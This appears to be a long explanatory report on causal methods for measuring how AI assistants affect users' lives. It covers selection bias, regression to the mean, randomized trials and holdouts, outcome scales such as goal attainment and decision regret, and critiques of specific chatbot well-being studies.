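# Measuring whether an AI assistant changes its users' lives: causal designs, evidence and ethics

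## Why comparing users with non-users misleads

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People use assistants for work and study, and for advice about money, health, quarrels and loneliness, so it is reasonable to ask whether their lives go better or worse as a result. The obvious method is to survey users and non-users and compare how many in each group reached a goal, regret a decision or feel satisfied with life. This comparison can mislead because the two groups usually differed before anyone used an assistant. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem.

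### Counterfactual outcomes and selection bias

Suppose Ana uses an assistant while she looks for a job. Her counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to her without the assistant, or with a different one. The assistant's effect on her employment after six months is the difference between that outcome and what happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the assistant helped Ana" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the alternative was a search engine, a friend or nothing at all. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, a difficulty Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

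What researchers can hope to estimate is an average effect, the mean difference, over a stated group, between outcomes with and without the assistant. The group matters. It may be everyone in the study, or it may be only the people who chose to use the assistant, in which case the average is the effect on users. A raw comparison gives neither. It sets users' outcomes with the assistant against other people's outcomes without it. Write Y₁ for a person's outcome with the assistant, Y₀ for the outcome without it, and E for an average. Adding and subtracting the quantity nobody sees, the users' average outcome had they gone without, splits the observed gap in two:

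E[Y₁ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users] = (E[Y₁ | users] − E[Y₀ | users]) + (E[Y₀ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users])

The first bracket is the effect on users. The second is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if the assistant did nothing. Holland derived a version for the case where the effect is the same for everybody, and the textbook section *Selection Problem* gives the general form. The split is algebra and holds in every dataset, but it is hard to estimate either term because the data contain only their sum.

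### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people each have a goal, and half of them are struggling when the study begins.

| Group | People | Reach goal without assistant | Reach goal with assistant | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 500 | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Others | 500 | 70% | 75% | 20% |

Suppose an assistant raises the success rate from 30% to 40% among struggling people and from 70% to 75% among everyone else. Of 500 users, 400 are struggling, and 160 of them succeed, as do 75 of the other 100, for a total of 235, or 47%. Of 500 non-users, only 100 are struggling, and 30 of them succeed, as do 280 of the other 400, for a total of 310, or 62%. A survey would find users 15 percentage points behind, and a journalist might wrongly conclude that the assistant harms them.

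Without the assistant, 120 of the 400 struggling users and 70 of the other 100 would have succeeded, or 38% of all 500. The effect on users is 47 − 38 = +9 points, and selection bias is 38 − 62 = −24 points. Together they add up to the −15 points in the survey.

Struggling is a confounder here because it affects both whether a person uses the assistant and how the person's life goes. If the survey had recorded who was struggling, an analyst could recover the true effects by comparing users with non-users within each group (40% against 30%, 75% against 70%). This method, called statistical adjustment, would work so well only because the invented population has a single confounder and the survey would have measured it.

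### People seek help when things are going wrong

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with confounding by indication, the bias that arises because people seek help when they are already struggling. In drug research, *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines it as bias that arises when the reason for prescribing a drug is itself linked to the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which can look like a cause of heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. In its second example, which is closer to the subject of this report, antidepressants can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because severe depression leads doctors to prescribe them. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* makes the same point with a story about aliens who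 notice that Covid patients on ventilators die more often than other patients, and who cause more deaths when they remove the ventilators to save everyone.

Something similar probably happens with chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and were markedly lonelier than comparable students. The more natural explanation is that lonely students went looking for company, but a survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that Replika made them lonely.

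Reverse causation occurs when the outcome drives the use. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among daily AI users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else, and the association remained after adjustment for age, income, education and similar traits. They wrote that the data fit AI use causing depression but are "equally consistent" with depression causing AI use, or with neither causing the other.

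Knowing whether assistant use or a change in the user's life came first is not enough to show whether the use caused the change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, consider a user who grows more isolated over months of use, where the assistant may be a contributor to the isolation, a response to it, or both. Someone who sees a divorce coming may also start confiding in a chatbot well before the divorce, in which case the chatbot use precedes the unhappiness without causing any of it.

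Tracking only users over time does not solve the problem either. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that the rise could reflect natural recovery or regression to the mean, which is the tendency of people measured at an unusually low point to score nearer their usual level next time. People often sign up for a mental-health app when they feel worse than usual, so many would probably have improved without it.

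A rough calculation shows how much of the gain regression to the mean could explain. In that study, baseline scores explained 28% of the variation in later scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the two measurements. If the spread was similar at both dates, a group selected for its low scores should move about 47% of the way back to the average of the population it came from. For this effect alone to produce the whole half-point gain, that population's average would have to be about 6.0. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite a higher cross-national average, 6.7. Ash may still have had an effect, since its users may come from a less satisfied population than the general public, but the gain alone is weak evidence of one.

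Entry rules make the problem worse. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, admitted 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety and reported that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations (Cohen's d) within ten weeks, which is a large drop. When a study admits people only while their symptoms are high, those symptoms will drop somewhat whatever treatment people get. Without an untreated group admitted under the same rule, nobody can tell how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

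### When the bias flatters the assistant

Selection can also favor users, because people who adopt a tool early or stick with it are often better off or more motivated to begin with. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 34.2% of daily AI users had household incomes of $100,000 or more, against 18.3% of other respondents, and daily users were about twice as likely to hold a graduate degree. The same users also had worse mood, so the raw gap in any life outcome would mix that disadvantage with the advantage of higher income.

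In a second study of Ash, the comparison made the app look good. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared 169 active users who had a chronic illness with 73 chronically ill people who had registered but hardly opened the app. Improved mental health was far more common among the active users (61.4% against 34.3%), who were also better at taking their medication. The article gives a likely explanation, the "healthy adherer" effect, in which people who keep up with one healthy routine tend to keep up with others. Respondents were also self-selected, since only 4.5% of the invited active users and 0.7% of the invited non-users finished the questionnaire. The article rules out a causal reading, yet it also converts the gap in missed workdays into savings of about $1 million a year for a hypothetical employer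 with 1,000 staff, a figure that is meaningful only if using Ash caused the gap. The company that builds Ash had paid three of the article's four authors.

The 1,000-person example can reproduce all of this. Keep the people and the assistant exactly as they were and change only who takes it up:

| Who uses it | Users succeed | Non-users succeed | Gap | Effect on users | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
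| 80% of struggling, 20% of others | 47% | 62% | −15 | +9 | −24 |
| 60% of struggling, 40% of others | 54% | 54% | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| 20% of struggling, 80% of others | 68% | 38% | +30 | +6 | +24 |

A null result, as in the middle row, can hide a real effect, though people tend to read it as reassuring. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives the example of a sailor who turns her rudder to offset each gust. The boat goes straight, and an onlooker concludes that the rudder is broken. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no association between overall AI use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. But searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms, and chatting for company with more. The overall null might mean that AI use does little or that opposite selection effects cancel out, and the survey can't show which.

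### A survey that cannot settle cause

*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China in July and August 2025 about how much affective support (comfort, company) and functional support (information, practical help) they got from conversational AI. A clustering algorithm sorted them into five profiles by their answers. The 154 people in the "Minimal Support" profile, who got the least of both kinds of support, had the highest average well-being, 3.60. The 378 in the "Emo-Companion" profile, who drew most on AI for comfort and company, had the lowest, 1.73. The gap is about three times the standard deviation within each of these two groups, 0.61.

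Relying on a chatbot for comfort may make people miserable, or people may equally turn to chatbots because they are already miserable. A third factor, such as moving to a new city, may also leave a person with fewer friends and lead them to use a chatbot more. Wang-Sun and colleagues state that their findings are not causal, and they ran no correlation analysis, though they note that the pattern fits a "compensatory hypothesis" on which people seek substitutes when they lack enough human support. They also compared styles of use and had no group of non-users.

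Their figures give another reason for caution. The Emo-Companion group reported receiving the least support from other people, as the compensatory explanation predicts, but it also reported the lowest need for support (1.55, against 3.08 in the Minimal Support group). The five profiles rank in the same order on well-being, need for support, support-seeking and support received. That looks odd if the scales measure different things, and participants' habits in answering questionnaires may partly explain it.

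### What random assignment does

All these biases arise because people decide for themselves whether to use the assistant. If it is assigned at random instead, such as by coin flip, who gets it is unrelated to how anyone's life was going, so the two groups would on average have had the same outcomes without it: E[Y₀ | assigned] = E[Y₀ | not assigned]. The selection-bias term is then zero on average, and, as Holland showed, the simple difference between the groups estimates the average effect. Regression to the mean and natural recovery still happen, but they happen equally in both groups and cancel in the subtraction.

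If we gave the assistant to a random 500 of the 1,000 people and everyone did as assigned, each half would include about 250 struggling people. The half with the assistant would succeed 57.5% of the time and the other half 50%. The difference of 7.5 points is the average effect over all 1,000 people. It is smaller than the 9-point effect for users because most people who choose the assistant on their own are struggling, and struggling people gain more from it.

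Random assignment balances the groups only on average. A single assignment might put 265 struggling people in the assistant group and 235 in the other, which is near the largest imbalance that chance would ordinarily produce with these numbers. That would bias the comparison by 2.4 points, a tenth of the 24 points caused by self-selection, and larger trials reduce this bias further.

Some trial participants ignore their assignments, so trials often report the intention-to-treat effect, which compares groups as assigned. When researchers cannot assign use at all, they may look for an instrument, which is something that changes use, is unrelated to confounders, and affects the outcome only through use.

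### Why one person's outcome stays unexplained

Random assignment recovers averages, but not Ana's counterfactual outcome. The textbook passage *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who receives standard treatment and lives four more years. With the new surgery, she would have died after one. Nobody treating her can know that, and her family may well spend years wishing she had chosen the surgery.

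Holland allows an exception for cases like a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on can fairly claim to know what happens with and without the flick, because the lamp responds the same way each time and earlier flicks don't affect later ones. A few uses of an assistant come close to this, such as correcting a spreadsheet formula that failed a minute ago. A career change or a reconciliation does not, because nobody can return to the same starting point and try the alternative.

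People make confident claims about how their lives would have gone without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a survey of 1,006 Replika users, thirty of whom volunteered that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Researchers should take such testimony seriously, and it is a good reason to run a trial. But none of the thirty could observe what would have happened without the chatbot, and neither can a family convinced that a chatbot ruined someone's life.

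Even if we knew the average success rates exactly, we wouldn't know how many people the assistant helped or harmed. Of the 400 struggling users in the example, 160 reached their goal, and 120 would have done so without the assistant. The assistant may have made the difference for 40 people and harmed nobody. It could also have made the difference for all 160 and prevented 120 others from reaching a goal they would have reached without it. A trial that compared only success rates would show a gain of ten percentage points in both cases.

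## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the follow-up

In the example of 1,000 people, everyone either reached a goal or didn't, and the assistant's effect was one number. In a real trial, that effect isn't defined until researchers decide what to measure, what the other group will do instead, and how long to wait. Suppose an assistant persuades job-seekers like Ana to turn down the first offer and hold out for a better one. After three months, fewer of them have jobs than in a group without the assistant, but after a year they earn more than that group. Compared with people who saw a careers adviser every week, they might be doing worse at both dates. All of these results can be true at once because they differ in outcome, comparison or date.

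Researchers should choose the outcome, the comparison and the length of follow-up before they see any results. If an assistant has no effect and a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the trial has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

### Scoring progress towards a goal

People use assistants for such different purposes that one questionnaire rarely fits everybody. Goal attainment scaling deals with this by letting each participant set a personal goal and then placing the result on a common scale. Kiresuk and Sherman developed it more than half a century ago for outpatient mental-health services. The participant and an interviewer describe five possible results in advance and number them from −2 to +2, with 0 for the result they expect. Berry, Marceau and Lunn (2023), in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a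 modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, give the example of someone in a rehabilitation program who remembers to bring a pen and notepad to five of her ten weekly group sessions:

| Score | Meaning | Sessions per week with pen and notepad |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Much better than expected | 10 |
| +1 | Better than expected | 9 |
| 0 | Expected | 8 |
| −1 | Worse than expected | 7 |
| −2 | Much worse than expected | 4 to 6 |

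Her starting point, five sessions, is already in the bottom level. If she makes no progress, she scores −2, and if she drops to two sessions, the scale has no level for that decline. Researchers who suspect that an assistant might make some people worse off would need to include at least one level below the starting point.

Many studies convert the scores to a T-score, on which 50 means that the goal came out as expected. With a single goal scored x, the T-score is 50 + 10x. With several goals, each with a score xᵢ and a weight wᵢ for its importance, *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* gives the standard formula:

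T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √(0.7 Σwᵢ² + 0.3 (Σwᵢ)²)

The 0.3 is the assumed correlation between a person's scores on different goals. Someone with one goal who beats it by one level scores 60, and someone with two equally weighted goals who beats both by one level scores about 62, because doing it twice is less likely to be a fluke. The formula treats every step as the same size, although the step from −2 to −1 may not be worth as much to a person as the step from 0 to +1. Berry and colleagues list this among the standard criticisms, along with subjective scoring and goals that are too easy or too hard.

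The scale is usable in a trial when participants write their goals before random assignment, because the two groups' goals are then equally hard on average. If they write them afterwards, the assistant may help its users draft more modest or better-defined goals, and those users could then score higher without having achieved more.

*Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* (Shwayder, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used this method with 400 heart patients aged 65 or over. Each patient set one goal, usually about walking or other exercise, before the researchers assigned them to usual care or to a home rehabilitation program with software, a fitness tracker and weekly calls from an exercise therapist. Three months later, 80.5% of the program group and 77.6% of the usual-care group had reached their goals, a difference that chance could easily produce.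 But 52.6% of the program group had done better than expected, against 34.2% of the usual-care group, and a test on the full range of scores favored the program (P = 0.006). If the trial had measured only whether patients reached their goals, the program would have appeared to make little difference.

The program had no significant effect on the trial's main outcome, six-minute walking distance, and patients' goal scores were not clearly related to changes in that distance. Goals may capture something that a walking test misses, such as getting to the shops without stopping. Patients with a friendly therapist may also have rated themselves generously. Patients knew which group they were in, although the staff who helped with the ratings did not.

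Participants' goals can also change during a study, sometimes because of the assistant. Suppose Ana writes down "get an accounting job" and, after a month of conversations, decides to train as a nurse. She has failed at her written goal but may be doing well at her new one. If analysts let participants substitute new goals, an assistant could raise its score by talking people into easier ones. Dropping everyone who changed goals is no better, because the assistant may have caused the change, and the people who remain are no longer a random group. It is probably safest to score the original goal for everyone and ask separately whether they still want it and why. A real drawback is that this penalizes an assistant that talks someone out of a bad plan, but readers can at least see the penalty.

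Berry and colleagues tested a partial check on generous scoring. Each of 25 women in a residential addiction program chose two goals from a menu of 20. The interviewer then picked other items at random and asked about them in passing, without presenting them as goals. Women who received cognitive training made more progress on their chosen goals than on these "control goals", while the comparison group showed no such gap. If the trained women had just felt positive about everything, both scores should have risen. The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited one group after the other instead of assigning women at random, so we can learn more from the study about the check than about the training. The check would be easy to add to a trial of an assistant, though a useful assistant may also help users make progress on the control goals.

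### Scoring regret

The usual measure of regret, the Decision Regret Scale, comes from medicine. Brehaut and colleagues published it in 2003, and according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* it is now the most widely used instrument for regret about health decisions. People rate how far they agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher scores for more regret, and the overall score is the average of the five.

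Low regret scores are normal. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, phoned 258 Canadian patients two weeks after they had made a decision with a family doctor. The average score was 11.7, and 43% of patients scored zero. An assistant cannot lower a score of zero, so a trial about everyday decisions would have little room to show a benefit. A score of 25 also doesn't necessarily indicate regret, because someone can get it by answering "agree" instead of "strongly agree" to each favorable statement and "disagree" instead of "strongly disagree" to each unfavorable one. Some researchers count anything above 25 as high regret, but Becerra-Perez and colleagues note that there is no agreed cut-off.

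Regret scores depend heavily on which decision people are thinking about. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average of 28.8 in a Canadian survey about respondents' most difficult decisions. An assistant can change which decisions people make, for example by encouraging them to confront a problem they would otherwise have left alone. The assistant group would then report on harder decisions and might show more regret, even if the assistant had helped with every one of them. Researchers can avoid this by asking each participant to name a pending decision before assignment, then asking about that same decision later.

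Luck is harder to deal with. The statement about harm is directly about how things turned out, and people's views on whether a decision was wise tend to depend on the result too. Some bad luck, such as a recession, would affect both groups equally, so in a randomized trial it adds noise without favoring either side. Other bad luck results from following the advice. Suppose an assistant recommends an operation that relieves pain in 80% of patients and leaves 20% worse off, and that these odds are well worth taking. A fifth of the people who follow the advice may strongly regret it, while people who never considered the operation have nothing similar to regret. The scale would then make sound advice look bad. It can also make poor advice look good, since people who never learn of a better option won't regret missing it. And people can regret the better choice, as Joyce's family might in the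 earlier example.

Researchers also can't assume that the scale works equally well everywhere. Answers to its five items are usually closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) above 0.8. But in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha was 0.401, which suggests that the items were not measuring one thing in that group. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* adds that the original validation never measured whether people's answers are stable over time, which matters to anyone comparing regret at two dates.

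### Demand effects and control conditions

Goal scores and regret scores come from people who know whether they had the assistant. Someone who enjoyed talking to it may rate the whole month more kindly. People's answers can also change because of what they think the study expects of them. This is called a demand effect, and it can produce an apparent benefit when nothing in their lives has changed. Researchers can reduce these biases by using payslips, exam results or medical records where these exist, and by asking how life is going before asking about the assistant.

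The choice of control condition matters at least as much. People in a passive control group get nothing new, though researchers sometimes promise them the assistant later, which makes them a waitlist control. People in an active control group do something else that takes time and attention, such as keeping a diary or using a different chatbot. A passive control comes closer to testing whether people are better off with the assistant than without it, but the difference between the groups also includes demand effects and the pleasure of taking part. An active control removes much of these effects. It also subtracts any benefit of the other activity, so if the two groups have equal outcomes, both activities may have helped or neither may have.

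### The AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice

The largest experiment discussed here, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), used an active control. The study, led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem in that area. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

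In eight of the conditions, people discussed their problem and received advice. These conditions covered every combination of whether the instructions to the model stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, people talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and social life before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score. This prevents anyone from picking out the questionnaire with the best result, but it could also hide an effect limited to one area, such as sleep.

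At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. That figure is less remarkable given that 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, since the model makes suggestions about hobbies too. Giving the model access to personal details raised the share in the personal-advice group from 73.6% to 77.7%. All of these figures are self-reported.

Immediately after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the groups did not detectably differ (−0.02, −0.07 to +0.04). Luettgau and colleagues describe the first result as a temporary reduction in well-being, but they also say that the hobby conversations gave a temporary boost. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show that anyone felt worse than before the conversation.

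At follow-up, the well-being of people who followed personal advice had improved by 0.11 more than that of people who received it and ignored it. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions had also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17. The difference between followers and non-followers is therefore not specific to advice about personal problems. Without the hobby group, the 0.11 gap could have been read as evidence that the advice worked.

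Random assignment does not protect the comparison between participants who followed the advice and those who did not, because the researchers assigned the conversations but participants decided whether to follow the advice. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as comparing users with non-users. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both take advice and start to feel better. People who want to please the researchers may say that they followed the advice and that they feel better. Luettgau and colleagues raise both possibilities, and a third, that acting on almost any suggestion does people some good.

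The timing at least partly supports the first two explanations. Followers were already ahead of non-followers minutes after the conversation, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group, before they could have acted on much of the advice. Following the advice cannot explain that early lead. It might explain some of the growth in the gap over the next few weeks, but so might a lasting difference between followers and non-followers.

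The trial provides fairly good evidence against a special benefit of personal advice, but little evidence about whether taking advice from a chatbot helps in general. If personal advice had raised its followers' well-being by 0.11, and the hobby chats and unused advice had done nothing, the advice groups would have finished about 0.08 ahead (75.6% of 0.11). The interval for the difference at follow-up only reaches +0.04, which is evidence against an effect of that size. But if following any kind of advice raised well-being by 0.11, the advice groups would have finished only 0.02 ahead, because the share of people who followed some advice was just 16 percentage points higher in those groups. That difference is too small for the trial to have detected.

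The study had no group without a chatbot. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both the advice and the hobby groups, but we don't know how it would have changed if people had spent those 20 minutes on something else. The findings on harm have the same limitation. By follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had got noticeably worse. The similar rates suggest that the topic of conversation made little difference, but they don't show whether talking to GPT-4o raised or lowered the risk. The design supports the abstract's claim that personal advice gave no additional benefit over casual conversation with the same model, but not the broader claim in the paper's full title that people follow advice from AI "but it does not improve their well-being".

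A single conversation with paid volunteers also differs from months of use by people who sought help on their own. The participants did not use GPT-4o quite as the public does, because a second model screened each reply for harmful advice and flagged replies were rewritten. Manual review suggested only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, so the filter probably had little effect on the averages, though it may have mattered for the few people who would otherwise have received harmful advice.

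### One chatbot, several comparisons

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared texting a chatbot with texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn published it in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* as *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, according to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-semester student they did not know, texting a chatbot named Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The researchers designed Sam to behave like an ideal friend, with a memory of earlier conversations. Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats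 a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The verdict on Sam therefore depends on the comparison:

| Sam's users compared with | Result for loneliness after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Their own starting level | About 2% lower |
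| Students who wrote one sentence a day | No apparent difference |
| Students who texted a peer | A smaller fall (about 2% against 9%) |

A company that followed only its own users could report the first row as a small success. The second row suggests that Sam did not cause the improvement, although with about 100 students per group the trial could have missed a modest effect. The third row would matter most to a university deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or pair students up.

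The outcome matters here too. UBC Psychology reports that students had less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so a trial that measured only mood at the end of each chat would have favored the chatbot. Interviewed by Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li compared Sam to a painkiller that temporarily eases a symptom. The section on short trials covers whether such early relief can ever stand in for a later outcome.

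Petrova notes that the pairs who texted each other also met briefly in the laboratory before they began, and that most students were not very lonely to start with. Another first-year student can suggest a study group or a party, which Sam cannot. This advantage of human company belongs in the comparison if the choice is between a chatbot and a pairing program. For someone with nobody to text at 3 a.m., the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be closer to the one-sentence journal or to doing nothing, and the trial had no group that did nothing.

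Day 15 may also be too early to compare the groups. Li told Hepburn that the chat rooms stayed open for another week and that 33% of the human pairs kept using them, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. The advantage of peer texting could have grown after the last questionnaire if some of these pairs became friends, or faded if they drifted apart.

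## Holding the assistant back from a random group

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of people who go without the assistant, or one of its features, for a time. In the simplest version, researchers recruit people who want the assistant, give it to a random half and ask the rest to wait. People's circumstances don't affect which half they are in, so the comparison starts without the selection bias that spoils a survey. Most problems arise later, when people ignore the assistant, find a substitute or stop answering questionnaires.

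### Setting up the trial

Researchers first decide who is eligible, because the result will be an average over only those people. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested an app called Mindsurf on women in Mexico aged 18 to 50 who had low or middle incomes and at least mild distress. Of 6,690 women who answered a screening survey, 2,923 qualified, 2,184 of those completed a baseline survey, and 1,964 signed a pledge to take part. The researchers assigned women to groups only after this last step. Many women who would have dropped out of the study probably left before assignment, so their leaving could not make the groups differ. But the result applies only to women willing to sign a pledge.

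The next choice is the unit of randomization. Assigning individuals gives the most information per participant, but it works badly when people who have the assistant share it with people who don't, as spouses might. Researchers can instead assign whole households, school classes or regions, but people in the same class tend to have similar outcomes, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each class and ρ is the correlation between two classmates' outcomes. With classes of 25 and a correlation of only 0.05, the trial needs 2.2 times as many people.

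Researchers also have to choose whether to hold back the whole assistant, one feature or one model version. Suppose a company removes voice mode from a random 1% of its users and sees no change in their well-being. Those users probably typed instead, so the result may only mean that typing is a good substitute for talking. The company could repeat the test with memory, reminders and web search and find no effect each time, even if the assistant as a whole changes people's lives a great deal. A controlled study by OpenAI and MIT compared people who used ChatGPT by text with people who used it by voice, and found mixed effects on well-being. That comparison is useful for choosing between text and voice, but it doesn't measure whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it.

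The length of the trial matters because people change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the total effect at a given date into two parts. The immediate effect is the effect of getting help for the first time on that date, and the habituation effect is the additional effect of having had help all along. If Ana makes better decisions in her first week with an assistant but later stops checking its advice, the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect may be negative. A one-week trial would mostly measure the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi focus on algorithms that recommend decisions to professionals such as doctors, but they argue that the same concepts apply to language models. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they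 reviewed dealt with changes that occur as people get used to the tool.

Finally, researchers need to collect outcomes outside the product. The assistant's logs contain no data on people in the holdout, and they stop covering people who quit, perhaps because things went badly for them. Angelucci and colleagues sent the same surveys and weekly WhatsApp questions to women with and without the app.

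### Analysis by assignment

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed their assignment. Write Z = 1 for people with access, Z = 0 for people in the holdout and Y for the outcome:

Intention-to-treat effect = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Researchers could offer the assistant to a random half of the 1,000 people from the earlier example. If, as before, 80% of struggling people and 20% of the others use it, then 54.5% of the access group reach their goal, compared with 50% of the holdout. The intention-to-treat effect is 4.5 points, half the 9-point effect on users, because half of the people with access never use the assistant.

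Dropping the people in the access group who never used the assistant would make a helpful assistant look harmful. Only 47% of the users in that group succeed, 3 points below the holdout, because most of them are struggling, compared with only half of the holdout. Randomization makes the full groups comparable, and removing people from them loses that protection. The section on encouragement designs explains how to estimate the effect on people who take up an offer without making this mistake.

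Microsoft's account of a randomized trial of its workplace assistant, Copilot, has the same problem. Workers with access read six fewer emails a week than workers without it, which is an intention-to-treat effect. Among heavy users the difference was 18, and Microsoft took this to show that people get more value as they make AI a daily habit. That may be true, but nobody assigned heavy use at random. Workers already trying to cut down on email may have used Copilot more and would have read fewer emails anyway.

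### How many people a holdout needs

People's lives vary so much that a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Let d be the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n) in the same units. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such an estimate, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So:

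d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

| True effect (d) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 0.2 points on a ten-point life-satisfaction scale whose standard deviation is 2. That is small for one person but could matter a lot across millions of users. Detecting it takes 1,600 people per group. The UBC trial of the chatbot Sam had about 100 per group, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

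Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so a trial needs many more people if some of those given access ignore the assistant. If the assistant improves users' well-being by 0.1 but only half of the access group use it, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 and each group needs 6,400 people. If one person in five drops out before the final survey, researchers who need 1,600 answers per group have to enroll 2,000. Measuring the outcome at the start and adjusting for it reduces the required sample by the share of later variation that the starting measurement explains. That share was 28% for life satisfaction in the four-week study of Ash, which would reduce 1,600 to about 1,150.

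### Rival assistants and spillovers

Contamination occurs when people in the holdout get something like the treatment anyway. Someone without ChatGPT can open Claude or Gemini, or read the AI summary above a page of search results. In the example, suppose half of the holdout members who would have used the assistant turn to an equally good rival. The intention-to-treat effect falls from 4.5 points to about 2.3, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. The smaller figure correctly measures what a company's own product adds in a world with competitors, but it understates how much AI assistance in general changes people's lives.

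Researchers can block rival assistants, but this puts participants in unusual conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which control participants had the internet but no language models. They came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, and worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, and participants were not allowed to email or message anyone for help. In a milder version, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers switched off Google's AI summaries for the control group and accepted that students don't normally search that way. Assistants can also be blocked at home with a browser extension. The one used in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) blocked 36 services, but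 that trial asked existing users to stop, a design the next section covers.

None of this would be practical for a year of someone's private life. An easier approach is to let people use whichever assistants they choose, ask both groups which ones they used, and publish the difference in use alongside the difference in outcomes.

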